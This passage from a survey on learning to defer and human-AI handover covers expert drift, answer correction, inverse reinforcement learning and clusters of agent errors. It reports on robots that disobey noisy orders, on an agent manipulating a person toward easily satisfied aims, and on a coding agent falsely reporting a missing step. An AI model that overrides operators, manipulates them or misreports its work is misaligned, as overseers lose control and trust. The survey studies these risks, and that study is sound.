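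This learner learns to predict the senior's answers and rates each of the junior's answers by that prediction, without estimating how reliable the junior is. It therefore still works if the junior's habits change. But if the junior knows something that isn't in the record, the learner may rate a correct answer as improbable and overrule it.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers a learner with even less information. It has no senior to consult, and experts may come and go. When the learner answers, the feedback shows only whether its answer was right, and when it defers, only whether the chosen expert was right. The learner therefore has to pick some actions at random to keep learning about all of them. Over T decisions, its regret against the best fixed rule of the same linear form grows in proportion to T^(2/3), or √T if the rule's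 scores satisfy an extra condition. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 or 1,000 after a million decisions.

### A reviewer who changes during the day

Most of these estimates treat reliability as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which their rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A spot check spread over the whole day would average these rates and so be inaccurate for both periods.

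Checking more recent cases doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. An accuracy near 80% estimated from the last 20 checked answers has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Measuring accuracy in each hour of an eight-hour shift to within 5 points would take nearly 2,000 checks in total.

In theory, the optimal rule stays almost the same, except that it uses the human's current chance of being right instead of a fixed one. Tracking drift helps only if the human is sometimes more accurate than the model and sometimes less accurate on the same kind of case. For example, a radiologist whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% should still get every case on which the model is 85% accurate.

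Mou and colleagues tried two ways of tracking changes in the human's accuracy during a session. One gives the network a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. The other adds a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and is told whether the human's last known answer was right. They tested both on sequences of 50 photographs, using simulated experts modeled on three real crowdworkers whose accuracy had changed sharply. Only 18 of the 2,571 workers in the data set lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

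| How the worker's accuracy changed | Ordinary deferral rule | Recurrent rule | Recurrent rule, never told the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed after about 120 of 200 images | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Dropped briefly, then recovered | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Declined late in the session | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When the experimenters replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were similar, although with 200 answers per worker the smallest gain could be chance.

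The last column shows that the network gained almost as much when it received no feedback, so it had mostly learned when to expect errors. It learned from the training data that this worker's accuracy collapses after image 120, and stopped deferring to her at that point. This would help with a radiologist who tires before lunch every day, but not with one who slept badly last night. In a test with an unexpected drop of 15 points, feedback contributed more, but still at most 0.6 points. When the sequences were longer than those in training and the third worker's accuracy fell by a further ten points, the recurrent rule did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary one.

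Mou and colleagues found that feedback kept much of its modest value when some results were wrong or missing. Late results did more harm because they described the expert's earlier performance. A harder problem is that the system learns how well the expert is doing only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to her when she tires, it can't detect that she has recovered. It therefore has to keep sending her a few cases, including some it expects her to get wrong. These can be routine cases, where her mistakes do little harm.

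### Correcting an answer after asking

In all of these methods, the learner either uses the human's answer unchanged or ignores it. This wastes information if her errors are predictable, because a learner can subtract a steady bias, though not noise.

Suppose a learner forecasts tomorrow's temperature with an average squared error of 4, and can consult an expert for a fee of 0.5, measured in the same units. The expert's forecasts run two degrees too high, which adds 4 to her average squared error, and her random errors add another 1. Her error plus the fee totals 5.5, so the learner should rely on its own forecast. If the learner can correct her forecast by subtracting two degrees, the total falls to 1.5, and it should consult her.

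Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, develop a learner that can discover this. Write h for the learner's own prediction and M for the expert's answer. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The learner fixes the function Δ before it buys the answer and applies it afterwards. In the experiments Δ is a cubic polynomial, so it can shift an answer, stretch it, or treat large disagreements differently from small ones. For each expert the learner mixes two versions, one fitted to her own past answers and one to everybody's, and gives more weight to whichever has worked better for her.

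The difficulty comes in the early rounds, when the learner has not yet learned the two-degree correction. It buys an answer, uses it almost unchanged and suffers a squared error of about 5. An ordinary learner treats this as evidence about the expert and estimates the total loss from asking her at 5.5. It then stops asking, so it gets no new answers from which to learn the correction and never learns that the correction would reduce the total loss to 1.5.

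Ordinary exploration allows for bad luck, which averages out, but an unfinished correction pushes every early result in the same direction. On average, the loss that the learner observes equals the loss under the best correction plus a gap, and the gap is never negative. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total of these gaps grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers bought. The learner can therefore calculate in advance how far its early experience might mislead it. It widens its margin of uncertainty by that much, and gives less weight to results from situations it has seldom met. It buys an answer if

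(estimated loss without asking) − (estimated loss with the best correction) − fee + (allowance for uncertainty)

is greater than zero. The allowance keeps the learner buying from an expert who might still prove useful, and shrinks as evidence comes in.

The resulting guarantee compares the learner with an ideal one that knows all the probabilities and picks the best expert and correction in every round, though it too must choose before seeing the answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total expected shortfall after T rounds is at most

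C × (√T + 1) × log((T + 1)/δ).

C is a constant that depends on the set-up, including the number of experts, but not on T or δ. If δ shrinks in step with T, the bound grows like √T × log T, so between 10,000 and a million rounds the average shortfall per round falls by about 85%. The theorem requires that

- the learner sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked;
- asking does not change the outcome;
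- outcomes and answers stay within known distances of the learner's own prediction;
- a fixed formula gives each expert's best correction from facts known before asking;
- the expected loss without asking, and the expected loss with the best correction, are both linear in such facts.

A weather forecaster easily meets the first two conditions, because tomorrow's temperature can be observed no matter who predicted it. An operator who approves commands meets neither, because if she blocks a deletion, her own answer prevents its outcome from ever being observed. The fourth condition rules out most drift, unless it can be predicted from something known in advance, such as the time of day.

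In tests on one synthetic and three weather data sets, the method had a lower total of squared error and fees than seven methods that used answers unchanged. It beat the best of them by 2% to 7%. Montreuil and colleagues also gave the same corrections to a simpler rule for deciding when to ask. That rule did equally well on three of the four data sets, so most of the improvement evidently came from correcting the answers. They tuned the size of the allowance on past data instead of using the theorem's values, so the tests don't directly check the guarantee.

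All of the experts were simulated sensors or other models. Unlike a sensor, a person who notices that the system always subtracts two degrees from her forecasts may start adding two. Correction also changes who decides, because this learner, in Neth's terms, receives information without deferring. That suits a forecast, but if the system could correct an operator's "block" to "allow", the operator would no longer have a veto.

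## Inferring what the human wants from noisy choices

Whether a learner should override a person's orders depends on what she wants, which the learner has to infer from her choices. For example, an operator who tells a coding agent to keep some old files may need them, or she may have misread the prompt. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the field that studies how to infer aims from behaviour. Its methods represent a person's aims as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They also need a model of how she turns aims into choices, because a click is stronger evidence of what she wants if she chooses carefully.

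### How much an order reveals

The usual model is the noisily rational human of the off-switch game, extended to any number of options. She chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/β) over all available actions b),

where Q(a) is what the action is worth to her, including its later consequences. Researchers call this *Boltzmann* choice. As before, a larger β means more noise. (Some papers define β the other way round.)

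Suppose the agent can free disk space by archiving old runs or by deleting them. The operator prefers one of the two by 1, and the learner initially treats both preferences as equally likely. If β is 2, she orders the option she prefers about 62% of the time, so each order to archive multiplies the odds that she prefers archiving by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Three such orders multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the learner's belief from 50% to about 82%. If the learner instead assumes β is 0.5, each order multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the same three orders raise its belief to 99.8%.

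If her β is really 2, three identical orders point to the wrong preference 18% of the time. The second learner assigns this a probability of about 0.25%. A learner that underestimates human noise therefore becomes overconfident and stops asking too early.

A longer run of choices could reveal that something is wrong. The learner predicts that she will repeat the same order 88% of the time, but she does so only 62% of the time. These choices can't show whether she is noisier than the learner assumed or has a weaker preference, because the formula contains only the ratio of value to noise. A preference of 1 with a β of 2 gives the same choice probabilities as a preference of 0.25 with a β of 0.5.

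Mistakes are also informative. Benavoli and colleagues point out that choices made without error reveal only how a person ranks the options, not how far apart they are. A Boltzmann human errs more often when two options are close in value, so her error rate shows how strongly she prefers one to the other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who are still learning a task. An observer who knows only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero can infer her preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she values the other actions. Estimating the whole reward function requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann choice.

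### Obeying orders or acting on inferred aims

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's aims from her orders and acts to serve them. At each step the human orders an action and the robot decides what to do. As in the off-switch game, both want the same outcome but only the human knows the reward function.

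Their first theorem is that the best inferring robot does at least as well, on average, as the obedient one, because obeying is one of the policies it can choose. The two robots behave identically only if the human is rational. In that case, every reward function consistent with her orders makes her latest order the best action, so the inferring robot has no reason to depart from it.

When the operator makes mistakes, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying. Suppose she orders it to archive three times and then orders it to delete. With β at 2, the robot still assigns a 73% probability to her preferring archiving. If it archives anyway, its expected reward is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 higher than that of a robot that obeys.

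Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2. A feature is a measurable property of an action, such as the disk space it frees, and the reward was a weighted sum of the features. The simulation drew new random weights for each episode and new features at each step. The robot estimated the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable. Its advantage over the obedient robot grew towards the maximum possible, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best. The maximum advantage was larger when the human was noisier, but the robot took longer to approach it because the orders were weaker evidence about the weights.

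A wrong β doesn't change what the maximum likelihood robot does, since it only scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. It can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, because that robot weighs the orders against its prior belief. Suppose the project's history makes it 90% likely that the operator prefers deleting, and she then orders archiving three times. If the optimal robot assumes a β of 2, its belief that she prefers archiving rises from 10% to only 33%, and it deletes. If it assumes a β of 0.5, the belief rises to 98% and it archives. The maximum likelihood robot archives either way. Milli and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does make the robot predictable, but in this example the robot makes the wrong choice whenever the prior is sound.

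### Aims that the learner cannot represent

The theorem assumes that the learner's model is correct, and the most damaging error in the simulations was a missing feature. Suppose a learner's model covers disk space and running time but not whether anyone can reproduce last month's results. The operator's orders to keep old runs then look like mistakes to the learner, which overrides them with growing confidence. In the simulations, robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than the robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they eventually reached the full advantage because they could learn that those features didn't matter.

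The difference arises because each added feature gives the robot more ways to explain an order. For example, a learner that scores clean-ups only by how much they delete, with a constant value per file, can explain an order to delete everything or nothing. It can't explain an order to delete half, because no constant value makes half the best amount, so it will disregard that order however often the human repeats it.

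Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features, similar to the prediction test that Carey criticized. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one separately, finds the weights that best explain it. If the model has the right features, those weights should nearly always make the ordered action the best one. If they often don't, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it switches to acting on inferred aims. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary robot when features were missing and no worse when none were missing.

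The test is weak when the human has few options. If she can only allow or block, some set of weights will explain either answer, as long as the model distinguishes the two outcomes. An operator who answers permission prompts could be protecting something the model leaves out, and the learner would still pass. A robot in the simulation that lacks only one of the ten features would also pass, because with ten actions the other nine features are enough to explain any single order.

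Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. Until the models are better, they advise designers to favor obedience by including too many features rather than too few, and by having the robot always obey at first. A designer can also have the robot obey at random with a probability that slowly falls to zero, which delays the gains from inference but doesn't eliminate them.

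If a robot that best serves a person's aims should sometimes disobey her, by the same reasoning it should sometimes take control away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise this concern in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and describe an agent that can push a person into behaving as if she had some easily satisfied aim. Even if the agent assigns a very low probability to that aim being hers, the expected reward from satisfying it can be large enough to justify the push.

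### Opposite aims behind the same behaviour

The methods so far assume that the form of the human's mistakes is known. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which represents the person's rationality, biases and habits and maps any reward function to a policy. The learner observes only the policy π, and every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

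Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the human's policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. More data would not help, since the result already assumes that the learner knows what the human would do in every situation. Whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

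Take an operator who approves every clean-up. All of these accounts fit her record:

- She wants the disk cleared and chooses well.
- She wants nothing in particular and allows everything.
- She wants to keep the files and gets it wrong every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last account, though it sounds absurd, can't be dismissed in the usual way, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce her policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But all three accounts have versions that are barely longer than that program. The first adds a line that awards 1 for whatever she does, and the second adds a line that sets every reward to zero. The third takes the first and puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner.

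A realistic account is longer because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but do not prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The problem of the minus signs is harder to avoid, because even if the realistic account were the simplest, its exact opposite would be only two symbols longer.

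Their example of opposite aims is a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which aim she has, but only if they already knew what each part of the reasoning referred to.

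People infer each other's aims, and often agree about what those aims are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and say that a learner needs some too, because it cannot get them from observation alone.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person's choices can be ambiguous even when she has only an ordinary bias and is not wrong about everything. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and an observer sees her picks but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds 20% of the time and another 60%, and she mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then seem to her to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose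 options really succeed 60% and 80% of the time would make the same picks with the same probabilities, however many picks she made. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 picks were right half the time when trying to distinguish such users. An observer that also saw the results could distinguish them.

### How far a wrong model leads the learner astray

Assumptions are necessary, but a designer will still get some of them slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

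In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the human can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and for any set of observed choices, one can construct a human who differs from the assumed model as little as one likes but whose real reward function is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because it changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data.

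They also prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the real and the assumed human).

Divergence here is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when a person's choices depend more sharply on her aims. The bound requires that an action that becomes less likely as some reward rises doesn't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this seemingly natural condition fails.

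To test the result on people, Hong and colleagues asked ten volunteers to land a simulated spacecraft. The volunteers tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually made the assumed pilot behave more like the volunteers, the error shrank, with no sudden failures. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and an operator's reasons for keeping a folder are harder to reduce to one number.

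Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. A learner that uses this model will identify the best actions as long as, in each situation, the human chooses the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. This condition allows many kinds of bias, but it excludes an operator who approves most harmful clean-ups out of habit. To rank all policies correctly, the learner's model of the human can be wrong only about β. A learner that has to decide when to ask needs to know more than the best action, because the value of asking depends on how bad the alternatives are. The model that assumes a perfectly rational human tolerates no errors.

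The learner also has to know how much the person discounts the future. Suppose she takes a benefit of 10 today over one of 11 next month. If she discounts by 10% a month, the later benefit is worth 9.9 to her now, and her choice makes sense. A learner that assumes 5% values it at 10.45, and has to conclude that she cares less about the later benefit than she does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in the discount rate or in the learner's assumptions about the effects of actions, for some reward functions the inferred one is almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward function.

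They also prove that slight changes in observed behaviour can completely alter the inferred aims. For example, if someone choosing between two options picks one 50.1% of the time and the learner records 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference. Reversing such a near-tie does little harm in the situation where it arose, but the harm could grow if the learner carries the inferred preference into a situation with higher stakes.

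Skalse and Abate criticize the reassuring result of Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a large distance, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but lead to opposite actions. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. The criticism is sound, but the 2024 theorems are also limited because they cover every conceivable reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer who can rule most of these out may avoid the worst cases. Better human models are thus likely to help where the possible aims are few and well understood, as with the landing pad, but nobody has a guarantee for open-ended aims.

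### Close calls and hidden differences

Much of this theory now matters for language models, because companies train them on people's comparisons of two answers. The standard method applies the Boltzmann formula to each pair, so it treats an even split of votes as a sign that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, objects that a comparison can be hard because the options are close or because the difference between them is hidden. The log-odds of a choice are, in Xing's model,

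default tendency + attention × difference in value,

and attention varies from one comparison to the next. An operator who allows half of all deletions may be indifferent to them, or she may care a great deal and be unable to see from a one-line request which ones do harm. Choices alone can't separate the three quantities.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. If the learner sees each pair equally often, the standard method ranks B first. It has to give each option a single score, and B's large win over C raises B's score above A's.

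Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. The best-fitting set of single scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is small but unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008). Xing notes that it could also come from pooling different voters and questions, so it is stronger evidence against single scores than for the attention theory.

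Collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to make up for low attention. When attention is low, halving it quadruples the number of comparisons needed to learn which option is better, and with no attention at all, no number is enough. For the coding agent, displaying a folder listing next to the request may therefore help the learner infer more about the operator's aims than a hundred more clicks would.

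### Narrowing the possibilities

A designer can start by assuming a particular kind of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several known biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice reduced a learner's accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. A Boltzmann learner infers that she values the two about equally, but one that accounts for her short-sightedness does not. Identifying a person's bias is difficult. Hong and colleagues cite an attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, which found this hard without prior knowledge.

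*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a less demanding way to train on human comparisons. The learner varies β across judgements, assuming more noise where the context makes a bias likely, and so gives those judgements less weight. This reduces the effect of the bias on training but doesn't recover what the person would have said without it, and it depends on someone recognising the contexts where bias is likely.

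Other kinds of feedback can help, because a bias that distorts one may not distort another. Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. Xing shows, with data from a perceptual task, that response times and eye movements carry information that choices lack. For example, an operator who splits her answers evenly and takes a second over each is probably not weighing the options. But each kind of feedback needs its own model of how people produce it, so the designer has more assumptions to get right.

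The most direct approach is to observe the person where her aim is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone cannot reveal both what people want and what they believe, but beliefs can be recovered if the reward is known. Its example is a server who gains 1 by winning the game and nothing by losing. The planted commands that measure an operator's catch rate work the same way. If she blocks 95% of planted deletions that would destroy needed files, but only half of the ordinary deletions that look similar to the learner, she is probably seeing a difference that the learner doesn't, rather than being careless.

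Even this rests on the normative assumption that she judges ordinary requests as carefully as planted ones. That assumption is modest and far easier to defend than a complete theory of her biases.

Biechy and colleagues studied a more intrusive test for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely. The test can reveal nothing about a user whose bias doesn't depend on her beliefs, such as one who overlooks some successes but never a failure.

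Biechy and colleagues don't recommend trying this on real users. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and the researchers want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They would limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part and can check the evidence themselves. They also warn that a user who persists may be right, and the observer can tell only if it has the correct answer from another source.

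## Handing over control during a task

A handover in driving, robotics or a long coding session changes everything that follows, unlike deferring a single X-ray. Whoever takes over inherits the situation the learner's earlier actions created and needs time to understand it. A request that comes too late may achieve little, even if the human is very good at the task.

### Two steps before the roadworks

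Suppose a learned policy is driving a car towards roadworks, which it handles badly. It can hand over to the human driver at the first step, while the road is still clear, or at the second, when the car is already among the cones. A failure counts as a loss of 100, and a handover counts as a loss of 4 for the driver's time and attention.

| When the car hands over | Chance of failure | Expected cost |
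|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 30 |
| At the second step | 20% | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| At the first step | 5% | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Handing over early gives the lowest expected loss, 9, but a rule that looks only one step ahead won't do it. At the first step the road is clear, so a handover adds 4 to the loss and prevents no immediate harm. At the second step a handover reduces the expected loss from 30 to 24, so the rule hands over then. If a handover added 12 instead of 4, handing over at the second step would raise the expected loss from 30 to 32. The rule would then never hand over, although an early handover would still reduce the expected loss to 17.

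Waiting does have the advantage of giving the car more information. Suppose that at the first step the car has only a probability p that there are roadworks around the bend, and that nobody fails if there are none. Handing over early gives an average loss of 4 + 5p. Waiting gives an average loss of 24p, because the car then hands over only if the roadworks are there. Handing over early is better if p is above 4/19, or about 21%.

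Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, compare three rules for when a learner should query an oracle while sharing control with a partner whose policy it can't see. Under the first, the learner asks when it expects an answer to greatly reduce its uncertainty about what to do. This rule fails if the learner is confident but wrong. Under the second, the learner asks when it gives its own preferred action too low a probability. Avraham and Mirsky warn that this rule can fail when an action's harm appears only several steps later, as in the driving example. Under the third, it learns by trial and error what asking is worth in each situation, including the effect on later steps.

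They also distinguish two kinds of adviser. A "teacher" knows the whole system and may recommend an action that looks wrong now but helps later. An "expert" knows only the partner's side and recommends whatever is immediately best for that side, which can mislead the learner.

### Comparing now with one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extend learning to defer to treatments that doctors adjust over time. At each step, their system compares two plans that differ only in who decides now. In one the machine acts, in the other the human does, and in both the system remains free to defer later. It defers now if

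P(V(machine now) < V(human now) − c) > τ,

where V is the expected total reward from this step to the end, c is the penalty for asking and τ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The formula contains a probability because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond. The method draws many models of patient response that are plausible given the records, calculates both values in each model, and counts how often deferring now is better. It works backwards from the last step, so it accounts for later deferrals when it evaluates an early one.

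In the driving example, handing over now costs 9 and waiting costs 24, so the car hands over early. (As printed, the paper's equations charge c for deferring now but not for deferring later, which slightly favours waiting. The comparison would then be 9 against 20, and the decision would be the same.)

Joshi and colleagues built an artificial test with eight states, one of which loses 5 points while the others earn 1. The machine makes its mistakes in three states that still earn points but lead towards the bad one. With no penalty for deferring, the full rule defers in those three states. A variant that considers just the immediate reward defers only in the bad state. The table gives the value each policy achieved at its best settings, with the share of steps deferred in brackets.

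| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | One-step rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV, switching to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
| HIV, drugs for another viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

In the artificial test, the one-step rule could do no better than defer at every step, which is the same as using the expert alone. In the diabetes simulator, it did almost as well as the full rule because insulin acts quickly. Looking ahead mattered more for HIV, where the virus gradually evolves in response to the drugs. In the first HIV test, the full rule's lead over the expert was within the margin of error, but the rule needed the expert for only a third of the decisions.

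The "expert" in these tests was always a treatment policy, either computed or taken from medical guidance, so no doctor took over a patient's care partway through. The method therefore assumes that a person who takes over at step ten will act as she would have if she had been in charge since step one.

### The price of switching

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add a charge for the switch itself, because each one adds to the human's mental load. The cost of each step is

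(harm from the action) + (charge for whoever has control) + (charge for switching, if control has just changed hands).

The best decision now depends on who was in control at the previous step. Suppose each switch adds a penalty of 4, and in heavy traffic the human driver reduces the total penalty by 3 per step compared with the machine. If the machine is driving, a handover isn't worthwhile for a busy stretch of two steps, because switching to her and back adds 8 and her driving removes only 6. It is worthwhile for three steps. Once she is driving, she should keep control through short quiet stretches. If the machine would reduce the penalty by 1 per step there, it should take over only when the quiet stretch lasts more than eight steps.

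The driver's behaviour is unknown in advance, so the system counts how often she takes each action in each situation and keeps a margin of error around each frequency. Before every trip, it chooses the switching policy that would be best if the driver, the machine and the road were all as favourable as those margins allow. This optimistic assumption leads it to give her control in situations where it has little data. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the system's regret relative to the best switching policy grows roughly as √T over T steps.

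Their simulated road has three lanes made of cells that contain clear road, grass, a stone or another car, with penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 10. The machine learned to drive on roads without traffic. The simulated driver estimates the penalty of each cell ahead with a random error (standard deviation 2) and steers for the cell with the lowest estimate. She would choose grass over clear road about 24% of the time, but a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 choices. Like the noisily rational human, she mostly makes mistakes that add little to the penalty.

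Over 20,000 trips of ten steps each, the system learned to have the machine drive on quiet roads and the human drive in heavy traffic. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm, but did better when there were ten drivers of differing skill, because it could pool what it learned about the road while learning about each driver separately.

The proof offers little reassurance about any particular driver. The simulation has about 1,900 possible situations, which makes the bound, even ignoring its constants, larger than the most harm the car could do in all 20,000 trips. The system also learns that a driver is bad in a situation by letting her drive in it, so an engineer needs a different kind of guarantee if even one crash is unacceptable.

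### A driver who changes when she receives control

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't affect how people drive, and acknowledge that this is often false. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) address the problem by training in two stages. The first stage trains both the machine's driving policy and the rule for who should drive, using records of the human driving alone. This stage is safe, but the records contain no handovers. In the second stage, the human and machine drive together while training continues, so the system can adapt to how the human drives after a switch.

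The simulation uses the same cell types and costs, with 20-step trips and a view of the next six rows. The first stage used 60,000 trips and the second up to 200,000. Straitouri and colleagues gave the human and the machine different blind spots in three scenarios.

- The human overlooks cars and the machine overlooks grass. Together they did better than either alone, and the machine drove about 45% of the time.
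- The human overlooks cars but wants to stay in charge, so each step of machine control costs 1. The machine sees everything. It drove only about 25% of the time, to avoid danger.
- The human overlooks grass and, at the moment she receives control, cars as well. The machine overlooks stones, and each step of human control costs 1.

In the third scenario, the researchers compared their method with a system whose machine policy stayed fixed after the first stage. In one example, the fixed system handed over control because a stone was ahead, which would have cost 4, but the inattentive driver steered into a car, which cost 10. The researchers' method, which kept learning, had adapted to her lapse and left the machine in control there. Its average cost was also lower in this scenario, while in the other two the systems performed about equally well.

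This supports training on real handovers, but the simulated driver's lapse lasted exactly one step and happened every time. A real driver's lapses would vary, and she can't make 200,000 trips for a system to learn them. A designer would have to rely on far fewer handovers or on a simulation of how people regain attention.

### Taking control back when errors cluster

When a coding agent is left to work alone, its operator must instead decide when to step in. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, argue that the operator should consider recent errors because errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong path although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing it.

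They model the rate of incidents as

current rate = baseline + (a boost from each past incident, fading with time).

This is a *Hawkes process*, a model first used for events that trigger further events. Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents per hour, and each incident adds 0.5 per hour, an increase that halves every hour. Just after two incidents in quick succession, the rate is 1.1 per hour, eleven times the baseline. After three hours without another incident, it is still more than twice the baseline, so the operator may have reason to keep checking even though the work looks fine again.

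Data from two archives suggest that earlier incidents help predict later ones. In 78 coding sessions held back for testing, which contained 52 incidents, the Hawkes model predicted the timing of incidents better than a model that ignored earlier ones. It also better predicted the timing of failures in 950 runs of a benchmark for agents. The gains were clearly above zero in both archives, but they don't show that one error causes the next. A hard task could cause both errors, in which case checking the agent's work after the first would do less to prevent the second. The labels in the coding sessions were also provisional.

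Yan and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who chooses how carefully to check the work and how urgently to switch control. She sets a switching rate rather than an exact moment. At a rate of two per hour, the average wait is 30 minutes and the chance of a switch within ten minutes is 28%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this model describes how a supervisor divides her time and can't replace an emergency stop.

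When the AI started in control, a learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never delegating. Without the timing of past incidents, the same learning method scored −97.2 when the human started in control, which is worse than never delegating.

The right amount of supervision depended heavily on how strongly incidents trigger one another. When the AI started in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9% at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. An operator would therefore need a good estimate of the strength, which a few dozen incidents are unlikely to provide. The simulation also assumes that checking weakens the chain of errors and that the supervisor notices every incident immediately. If she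 notices late, more incidents can accumulate before she steps in.

### What takeovers and silence reveal

A human who takes over has made two decisions: that now is the time to intervene, and what to do with the controls. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, separate the two. The probability of an action a is

g × (probability that the human chooses a) + (1 − g) × (probability that the learner chooses a),

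where g is the probability that she intervenes, given the last few moments. A person can be good at noticing trouble and poor at fixing it, so a learner that treats the two as one skill will draw the wrong lessons.

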